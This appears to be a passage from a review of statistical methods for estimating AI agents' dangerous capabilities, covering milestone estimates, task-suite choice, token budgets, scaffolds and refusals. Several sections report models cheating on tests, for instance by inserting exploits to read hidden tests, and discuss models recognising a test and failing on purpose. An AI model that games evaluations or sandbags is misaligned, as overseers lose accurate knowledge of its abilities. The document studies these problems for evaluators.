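Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, using GPT-4o for most tasks and the older GPT-3.5-turbo for the rest. The tasks involved running code and solving puzzles, and the team chose highly sequential ones, which should favour the milestone method. They ran each whole task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. Later milestones started from randomly chosen runs that had passed the previous one.

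The whole-task runs were scored in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order, and at the end. Under the looser rule, only the final answer counted.

With the strict rule, the milestone estimates matched the measured rates well, and only one of the ten rates fell outside its 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven did, and in all seven cases the milestone estimate was too low. Five of the tasks show the range:

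| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Strict rule | Final answer only | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Follow clues through folders | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Apply the Collatz rule in scripts | 67% | 75% | 72% | 76% | 14% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

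The count of seven slightly overstates the problem. On two tasks, including the Collatz one, the measured rate was less than two points above the limit, and with 100 runs such a rate is uncertain by about eight points either way. On the freon and folder tasks, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. In each, 33 of the 100 runs reached the right final answer without submitting the right milestones in order.

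Those 33 runs illustrate why milestones tend to underestimate the chance of success. The product gives the chance of success along one route, but the agent may have others. It can do steps in a different order, as when fixing bugs in a program, or skip a step and guess. It may also find a method the evaluator didn't foresee. In one task, the team expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model used marathons per hour. An agent can also pass a milestone and forget to submit the answer. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to grow as tasks become more complex, because a fixed list of steps will cover fewer of the possible solutions.

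The starting state can also cause errors. In the program-modification task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Attempts at the second milestone started from those solutions, which probably explains why the estimate was too low even under the strict rule. When the team started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, more than four times the rate measured under that rule.

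That task is the only one of the ten with a success rate below 20%, although the method is meant for rare successes. It also has the largest relative error. Three successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between 0.6% and 8.5%, so even the lowest plausible rate is above the milestone method's limit of 0.3%. But one task and two old models are weak evidence of how large the error usually is.

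Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates were below the final-answer rate on every task and showed little relation to it. The doubling task has eight milestones, and picking the first message at each one adds 8 bits in total. That converts to a success rate of 0.4%, but GPT-3.5-turbo succeeded 96% of the time. The team ran the method only three times per task, but more runs would not remove the bits added for easy steps.

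One attempted fix has an expert count how many of ten sampled messages make progress and uses that share as the step's success rate. This gave an estimate of 98% on the doubling task but only 24% on the freon task, where the true rate was 91%. The method treats every message that doesn't make progress as a permanent failure, but agents can sometimes recover from a bad step.

Starting from a human-written solution can make a system look more capable than it is, but most of these errors make it look less capable. An evaluator who uses a milestone estimate to argue that a model can't do something dangerous therefore has to show that there is no other practical route. This is plausible for a few tasks, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where an agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, in that order.

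### How many attempts a clean sheet covers

A developer who knows the correct success rate for one run still doesn't know what happens when someone keeps trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study this problem for what they call a clean sheet, a record in which every run at every milestone failed. They show that the same clean sheet can support conclusions about many further attempts or very few, depending on what the system loses when it fails.

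Their example is the "Implement paper" record, which has ten failures at each of four milestones. They want to be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone, so completing the task takes at least four attempts.

The first step resembles the simple bound. If every milestone has success rate *p*, the chance of forty failures is (1 − p)^40, which is 2.5% when *p* is 8.8%. The four rates could differ between milestones, but their product is largest when they are equal, so it is at most about 0.006%, or 1 in 16,600.

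Suppose first that each failure sends the system back to the beginning. To complete the task, it needs four successes in a row. In *B* attempts there are B − 3 places where such a streak could end, so the risk is at most

(B − 3) × 0.088⁴

With the unrounded rate, the formula gives a risk below 1% for up to 169 attempts. It slightly overstates the risk, because a system that gets past the first milestone and then fails has used more than one attempt. A computer-assisted proof that accounts for this raises the limit to 185.

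Suppose instead that the system keeps every milestone it has passed, so its four successes no longer have to be consecutive. Ten attempts contain only seven possible streaks of four, but 210 possible sets of four. At 8.8% per milestone, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and just over 1% in eleven, so the record of failures supports a chance below 1% for only ten attempts. After 169 attempts at this success rate, the system would almost certainly have finished.

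More testing also helps much less if the system keeps its progress:

| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts covered if a failure erases all progress | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

If every attempt fails, doubling the number of attempts at each milestone halves the highest success rate consistent with the results. With four milestones, the highest plausible chance of passing all of them in a row falls by a factor of about 16, so success remains unlikely over roughly 16 times as many attempts. If the system keeps its progress after a failure, success remains unlikely over only about twice as many.

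The number of failures an evaluator needs depends heavily on whether failures erase progress, especially in long campaigns. To limit the risk to 0.01% over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures if every failure erases all progress, but about 16 million if none does.

Real tasks often fall between the two cases. A hacker who has stolen a password may keep it after a failed attack on the next machine, but lose access to the network if the attack sets off an alarm. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model this as a chain of segments in which a failure erases only the progress made in the current segment. Given many attempts, the system will almost certainly get through the short segments. An evaluator should therefore use most of the runs on the long segments, divided about equally among the milestones in them.

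### What the calculation takes for granted

The figures of 169 and 10 hold only if a system in real use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say that the tests don't check it. It fails if the system learns from earlier attempts, or if the evaluator's prepared starting states are harder to work from than the ones the system would reach by itself.

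The error can be in either direction, as with the human-written solution that raised an estimate from 0.1% to 4.3%. *SWE-Residual* (2026) describes one way to measure such effects for coding agents. It compares an agent's success rate from a clean start with its rate on the same tasks from states that other agents left behind. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could similarly compare prepared states with ones the system reached unaided. But this comparison is impossible for later milestones if the system has never passed the first.

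The calculation also leaves out alternative routes and skipped milestones, which were the main causes of underestimation in the Højmark study. A task that the evaluator divides into four milestones may have a shortcut that needs only two.

Successes at different milestones may also share a cause. Suppose 5% of users know a prompt that makes the system succeed at everything, and the other 95% always fail. Tests with randomly chosen users would find a 5% success rate at each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives 0.25%, but 5% of users would complete the task. A hidden cause like this distorts the bound for several milestones more than the simple bound for whole runs, because multiplication is what makes the milestone bound so low. A model that recognises a test and deliberately fails would also produce a long run of failures that reveals little about its ability.

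### Sampling methods for rare successes

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing methods from physics and chemistry for estimating the probability of rare events, rather than looking for better milestones. In one of these methods, weighted ensemble sampling, the evaluator starts many runs, copies those that seem to be heading for success, and drops some of the others. Each copy carries only part of the original run's weight, so the copying doesn't inflate the final estimate. Unlike the milestone method, this doesn't require every success to follow the same steps.

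Researchers have since tried such methods on language models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses the approach to estimate how often a model gives a rare response to a fixed prompt, copying partial responses that look promising. Ordinary sampling may need about a million responses to reliably measure the rate of something that happens once in 100,000.

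*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a related technique, multilevel splitting, guided by the model's internal activations. The technique produced fewer estimates of exactly zero than the comparison methods. The paper also proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimation more heavily than overestimation, which suits estimates of dangerous capabilities.

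Long agent tasks are harder to sample in this way than single responses. Whenever a run branches, the evaluator has to copy the whole simulated network along with the text. The evaluator also needs some sign of progress to decide which runs to copy. If a run takes an unusual route to success and doesn't show that sign, the evaluator may drop it before it succeeds, and with few runs the estimate can again be zero.

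## How the choice of tasks changes the estimate

METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its time horizons, more important than any choice in the analysis. Its suite has only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly affect the result. We can isolate this effect with the invented ladder by removing rungs while keeping the system the same.

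### Missing rungs

Suppose an evaluator does ten runs on each remaining rung of the ladder. The ranges below cover 95% of logistic fits, under the same approximation as before.

| Rungs on the ladder | Median hardest rung solved | Range of fitted 50% points |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, 15 min to 32 h | 8 h | 1 h 17 min to 3 h 6 min |
| 15 min to 4 h | 4 h | 1 h 12 min to 3 h 21 min |
| 15 and 30 min, then 8 to 32 h | 8 h | 56 min to 4 h 18 min |
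| 15 min to 1 h | 1 h | no usable range |

When the ladder ends at 4 hours, the first-success rule gives an estimate of 4 hours 96% of the time. On the full ladder, it would give the same system an estimate of 16 hours or more about half the time. A developer who wanted a low estimate under this rule could leave out the hard tasks. The 50% point hardly changes when the ladder is shortened, because there are still tasks both easier and harder than that point.

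When the ladder ends at 1 hour, the system still passes 73% of runs on the top rung, so the evaluator has to extend the curve beyond the data to find where it reaches 50%. If the system passes 10, 9 and 7 of its ten runs on the three rungs, from shortest to longest, the fitted curve reaches 50% at 1 hour 22 minutes. Moving one success from the shortest rung to the longest, which makes the results 9, 9 and 8, raises that estimate about sevenfold, to about 10 hours.

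Some results don't yield a sensible estimate. About 13% of the time, the 1-hour rung produces at least as many successes as the 15-minute rung, so the fitted curve doesn't fall and never reaches 50%. In another 17% of cases, all the failures are on the 1-hour rung, and the best fit is a vertical drop at 1 hour. Putting tests both near the current estimate and above it, as Bova and colleagues advise, would avoid this.

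A gap in the middle of the ladder causes a different problem. When there are no tasks between 30 minutes and 8 hours, the true success rate is 88% at 30 minutes and 12% at 8 hours. A curve that drops sharply at 45 minutes could fit those results as well as one that drops at 6 hours, and only the assumed logistic shape puts the crossing at 2 hours. The first-success rule does worse. It estimates 8 hours or more 86% of the time and 30 minutes in nearly all other cases, so luck alone can change the estimate by a factor of 16.

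Using only one task at a given difficulty level may be little better than using none. Suppose half of all 2-hour tasks are as easy for the system as ordinary 30-minute tasks, and half are as hard as ordinary 8-hour tasks. An evaluator with one 2-hour task will measure a success rate near 88% or near 12%, although the average for 2-hour tasks is 50%. Running that task a thousand times gives a more precise success rate for that task, but doesn't bring the estimate closer to the average.

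### The ceiling effect in METR's and AISI's suites

Real suites lack tasks at the highest difficulties, where tasks cost the most to write and to time. METR's has none longer than 30 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs some tasks that are too hard for a model in order to bracket its ability, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extrapolating the assumed curve beyond the tasks in the suite.

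As a check, METR relabelled every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task and fitted the curves again. The 50% points of recent models fell by 10% to 15%, but some stayed above 8 hours. The relabelled suite had no tasks longer than 8 hours, so those estimates were extrapolated from the fitted curves.

In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even its newly enlarged task suite as nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR therefore published the model's figure as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Because the interval starts well below 16 hours, the data do not strictly support "at least".

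AISI's hacking suite has the same problem at shorter lengths. It has six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and AISI has only a few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

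Solving six tasks out of six also doesn't show that a system can solve nearly all long hacking tasks. If the six are a random sample of such tasks, each of which a system either always or never solves, a system that can solve only 54% of them would still have a 2.5% chance of solving all six. AISI acknowledges that a bigger sample could include long tasks that models find harder or easier, which would lower or raise the estimate.

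How much a ceiling matters depends on where the capability threshold lies. If a system solves nearly every task up to 12 hours long, the evaluator can conclude that it has crossed a 4-hour threshold without knowing its exact 50% point, but can't tell whether it has crossed a 40-hour threshold.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to distinguish between models on tasks that have become too easy by comparing how they solve them. It treats a task as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year all solved it. An AI judge compares pairs of transcripts of correct solutions, and a statistical fit to its judgments predicts each model's ability on harder tasks. The squared prediction error was 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline that gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models.

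The method failed in one case, when judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which were a new kind of system. Evaluators whose tasks have become too easy most need warning of this kind of jump in capability.

### METR's change of suite

In January 2026 METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The figures below are in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals, and predate the correction of March 2026.

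| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |

For Opus 4.5, the estimate rose only from 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite to 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one. The interval became much narrower, with the ratio of its upper end to its lower end falling from 11.5 to 4.3. METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, but on the old tasks this alone lowered the estimate only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes.

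GPT-5's central estimate was 2 hours 18 minutes on the old suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on the new one. The two intervals overlap heavily, so the results don't contradict each other. But a developer who had set a capability threshold at 3 hours and used only the central estimate would have judged GPT-5 to be below it on the old suite and above it on the new one.

The new tasks also changed the estimated speed of progress, because estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of updating the task pool without rigid selection criteria.

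METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the other 26 times are estimates. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the intervals around the time horizons widened by 14%, so most of their width must come from other sources, such as which tasks are in the suite. But the 14% covers only errors that differ from task to task. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

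### Near-duplicate tasks

Writing a variant of an existing task takes less work than inventing a new one, so test suites accumulate families of similar tasks. METR's tasks belong to about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. A system that can do one task in a family can usually do the others, so a large family can dominate the result for its difficulty level.

Imagine an 8-hour rung with 20 tasks. Sixteen are versions of one web-server attack, all of which the system always completes. The other four are unrelated to each other, and the system never completes any of them. The success rate for this rung depends on how the evaluator weights the tasks:

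- With equal weight for every task, it is 16 out of 20, or 80%.
- With equal weight for every family, it is 1 out of 5, or 20%.
- With METR's 1/√n weighting, the sixteen variants count as four tasks, and it is 50%.

The first figure is the system's success rate on a task picked at random from the suite, and the second is its success rate on a kind of task picked at random. METR's weighting is a compromise between the two, because sixteen variants of a task provide more evidence than one task but less than sixteen unrelated tasks.

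Nguyen and Fithian scored their predictions under all three weightings so that their comparison of statistical models wouldn't depend on the choice of weighting. The choice matters little on METR's suite, where dropping the family weights changes the time horizons by less than 10%. It could matter much more in a small suite with one big family near the threshold.

Near-duplicates also make an estimate look more certain than it is. An evaluator who treats the sixteen variants as separate evidence will report an interval that is far too narrow. METR avoids this by resampling whole families.

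### The tasks and the population they stand for

An evaluator may want to know how well a system does on the tasks in the suite, or how well it would do on the much larger set of tasks that the suite represents. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) separate these two questions in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. With enough runs, an evaluator can measure the average success rate on the suite as precisely as desired, but some uncertainty about the larger set always remains because it includes tasks that aren't in the suite.

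Suppose the suite has *M* tasks, drawn independently from the population, and the system gets *N* runs at each. The variance of the average success rate, as an estimate for the population, is

(τ² + s²/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and *s*² is the average variance of a single run on a given task. Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

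Take the 2-hour rung again, with half its tasks at 88% and half at 12%. Then τ² is 0.145 and *s*² is 0.105. The table shows the standard error, the typical size of the error, in percentage points:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Error for these tasks | Error for all 2-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 19 |
| 40 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

Going from 40 runs to 4,000 on the same four tasks improves the estimate for 2-hour tasks in general by about one point. Spreading the original 40 runs over 40 tasks cuts the error by more than half.

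Milletarì and Kundu simulated a similar case with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating all 400 runs as if they came from separate tasks gave 2.5 points, making the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

METR's description of GPT-5 suggests that τ² is large in practice. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, then with METR's usual six runs per task, over 90% of the variance comes from the choice of tasks, so further runs of the same tasks would hardly reduce it.

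The formula requires tasks drawn at random, but evaluators don't choose them that way. They pick tasks that a program can score and that one person can finish without outside help. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that AI agents did worse on messier ones. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that this bias is large. He finds that, on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He mainly criticizes those extrapolations, so his finding is weaker evidence about the values METR measured.

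It is also unclear how far the criticism applies to dangerous capabilities. Much office work has vague goals that no program can check. An attacker trying to break into a server has a clear goal and can often see at once whether an exploit worked, so the work is much closer to a benchmark task. Attackers can also choose the targets that suit the system best, so its average performance across a population of targets may understate the danger.

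METR's newer evaluations partly cover the messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, gives results for public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

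Adding such tasks to the series covers more of the work that matters for automating AI research. But where staff have to judge whether an answer is useful, the pass mark becomes a matter of opinion. For hacking, AISI is instead building new simulated networks, including some with active defences.

### Faulty and leaked tasks

Some tasks measure nothing useful because they are broken. When METR revised the suite of 170 tasks it had used for a published and widely cited measurement, it removed 15 and rewrote the definitions of another 40, almost a third in total. METR says the changes generally dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks that were easy to pass by cheating.

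The effect depends on the direction of the fault. Suppose that on every rung of the invented ladder, one task in ten has a scorer that rejects every answer. Alternatively, suppose that the system always passes one task in ten, because the solution was in its training data or the scorer is easy to fool. Reading the points directly from the resulting success rates gives:

| Point | Sound tasks | One in ten always fails | One in ten always passes |
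|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46 min | 28 min | 50 min |
| 50% | 2 h | 1 h 43 min | 2 h 20 min |
| 10% | 9.2 h | 8.5 h | never reached |

Neither broken scorers nor leaked or easily fooled tasks change the 50% point much. Broken scorers distort the 80% point most. Leaked or easily fooled tasks make the 10% point impossible to find, because the success rate stays above 10% however long the tasks get. An evaluator who uses a low success rate because an attack needs to work only occasionally therefore has to check each success on the longest tasks.

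An evaluator can look for leaks by comparing results on public tasks with results on private ones. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR recalculated the time horizons without them. Most models' 50% points changed by no more than about 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in between 0% and 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimisation tasks. METR therefore thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate.

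## How the evaluator's choices change the estimate

Two evaluators can test the same model on the same tasks and report very different levels. One may allow longer runs, count cheating as success, or use a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. These choices can change even a 50% point several-fold. The number of runs also matters, especially under the first-success rule.

### Token budget

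An agent working on a long task uses up tokens by repeatedly rereading its earlier output and the results of its commands. When the token budget runs out, the run ends and usually counts as a failure, even if the agent was close to a solution.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that larger budgets rarely changed results until recently, because most models got stuck early and wasted the extra. AISI and Irregular each tested models released through November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks, with much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also gained, but less.

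AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar pattern, with no plateau, in tests on simulated networks. An evaluator therefore can't count on finding a budget at which a model has shown everything it can do.

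On the invented ladder, suppose a larger budget raises the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 5% to 30% and increases the log-odds of success on all the other rungs by the same amount. The 50% point then rises from 2 hours to about 9 hours.

Lyptus Research measured an increase of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The Decoder reports that the model's 50% point for hacking tasks rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. At the pace Lyptus estimates for the field, models would need about ten months to improve that much.

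Some of the gain may come from giving the model a second attempt at the tasks it failed, rather than from the extra tokens. An unsigned online summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, states that Lyptus reran only the failures. On the invented ladder, rerunning every failure once with the *same* budget raises the 50% point from 2 hours to 3 hours 41 minutes if the runs are independent. The effect would be larger on a flatter curve, and much smaller if repeated runs of a task usually end the same way, as they do in METR's data.

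In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) avoid this problem by running each task with a large budget, then checking which solutions came within a smaller one. On Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded in 76.1% of runs within $0.80 per run and in 86.4% within $2.10. Both figures come from the same runs, and the agent didn't know its budget, so the difference is due to the budget alone.

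AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because they produce few successes. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as the evaluator pays for runs that are making no progress. AISI recommends looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

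Choosing the budget with the lowest cost per solved task is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it can miss dangerous abilities, because the relevant budget for a capability threshold is what an attacker could afford. DeepSeek v4 Flash cost $1.03 per solved task with the smaller budget and $1.45 with the larger one, so an evaluator using this method would pick the smaller and measure a success rate ten percentage points lower. Each additional task solved with the larger budget cost about $4.60, which would hardly deter an attacker. Even AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

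AISI nevertheless keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons. If it gave each new model a larger budget, it couldn't tell how much of the progress came from the models and how much from the larger budgets. The cap also keeps success rates low enough to fit a curve. But recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so the capped trend probably understates how fast models' full ability is growing. AISI's capped figures are useful for comparing models, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold also needs results with a large budget.

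### Runs in which the model cheats

METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR produced three estimates of the model's time horizon from the same set of runs (11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours) and considers none of them robust.

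The invented ladder can reproduce this. Suppose the system does ten runs on each rung and cheats more often as the tasks get longer:

| Rung | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 min | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 h | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 h | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 h | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 h | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 16 h | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 32 h | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If cheating counts as failure, the fitted 50% point is 2 hours. If it counts as success, the success rate never drops below 70%, so the ladder has no 50% point. If the evaluator drops the cheating runs, the 50% point is about 3 hours 10 minutes, but this estimate depends on very few long runs, with only one left on the 16-hour rung and none on the 32-hour rung. When METR dropped GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, it also had no data left for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval around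 its 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours.

An evaluator who counts cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Sometimes it probably could have, so the estimate tends to be too low. An evaluator who drops the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have succeeded in them as often as it did in its other runs on similar tasks. This overestimates the model if it mostly cheats when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success makes sense only if the cheating itself demonstrates the ability being measured.

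In a hacking test, a model that breaks into the scoring system instead of the intended target might still deserve credit. Both take some of the same skills, and an attacker has no reason to follow the rules of the exercise. Evaluators should therefore look at what the model did in each case, since finding an answer in an unprotected file is much weaker evidence of hacking ability than extracting hidden source code.

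Evaluators can also disagree about which runs involved cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses two judges to decide whether an agent took them. On the group of tasks where the judges agreed least, one found cheating in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

METR believes the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. *BAITBENCH* tested the effect of the scaffold by moving two models from their own coding software to shared software. GPT-5.4's cheating rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant.

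### Scaffold

The largest measured effects come from comparing a basic set-up with a carefully tuned one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. On the invented ladder, the same shift in log-odds would raise the 50% point from 2 hours to about 4.6 hours.

The differences between well-developed scaffolds are usually smaller. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three on 50 tasks with two models. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. On the invented ladder, raising the success rate on 2-hour tasks from 50% to 58% would move the 50% point from 2 hours to about 2.5 hours if the whole curve shifted with it.

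The scaffold's effect depends on the model, so evaluators can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran 570 cases both in Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, and in software associated with each model's family. DeepSeek's model did 4.4 points better in its own software than in Inspect, while the GLM model did 6.8 points worse.

A model can also solve different tasks under two scaffolds even when its average scores are similar. In the same study, a Qwen model solved 75 cases only in its own software and 59 only in Inspect. The net difference was 16 cases, less than 3% of the total, but the outcome differed on almost a quarter of the cases. Under the first-success rule, switching scaffolds could therefore change the result even if the average stayed the same.

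Small comparisons can exaggerate the effect of the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's average score by 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. But each task had only one run per setting, and the paper estimates the noise from single runs at about two tasks.

The scaffold has a much bigger effect on how many tokens a model uses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found a 40-fold range in tokens per solved task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would probably cut off many more runs with the second scaffold. Two scaffolds with nearly the same success rate on a generous budget may therefore have very different rates on a tight one.

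For people with little hacking experience, a better scaffold may matter more than these figures suggest. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that hard hacking tasks are now broadly accessible to anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both novices and fairly technical users had failed at these tasks with 2025 chatbots. The models also improved over the same period, so the change isn't all due to the scaffold.

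### Safeguards and deliberate failure

A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests or add filters that block them. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, a capable model with strict safeguards can score lower than a weaker model without them.

Kassianik and colleagues ran each of 39 Cybench tasks three times, for a total of 117 runs per model. The success rates in the last column, calculated from their counts, leave out the runs that ended in refusal:

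| Model | Runs refused | Success rate, all runs | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, ranks last at 9.4% if refusals count as failures and first at 100% if they are excluded. The 100% isn't a reliable estimate of its ability either, because it is based on only 11 runs and the safeguards may have blocked the hardest tasks most often. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs, so they can't be used to estimate its ability. On defensive tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nothing and earned 91.4% of the available points.

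The cleanest way to measure the effect of safeguards is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without them. METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a version it calls "railfree", but its report doesn't give separate results for the two.

If a developer wants to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the evaluator should test it without safeguards, because users may find ways around them and thieves could steal the model and remove them. Tests with the safeguards on measure how much help an ordinary user can get from the released product, so a low score on them doesn't support a claim that the model lacks the ability.

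A model can also recognise that it is being tested and fail on purpose, which lowers the estimate without any visible refusal. Suppose the invented system deliberately fails one run in five, whatever the length of the task. Its 50% point, read directly from the success rates, drops from 2 hours to about 1 hour 24 minutes. It no longer has an 80% point, because its success rate stays below 80% even on the shortest tasks. More runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, which makes deliberate failure harder to rule out but doesn't prove it.

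### Model checkpoint and human times

Developers often keep training a model after sending it to testers, so the version they release may be more capable than the one the testers evaluated. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack twice as often as the first, though part of that gain may be luck. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, even without a new release.

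The estimate also depends on where the human times come from. *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts them from AI results instead of timing people on every task. It puts the best models' 50% point at about 2 hours and their 80% point at about 40 minutes. The best model it covers is Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR's original suite gave a 50% point of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% point of 27 minutes. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the human times alone.

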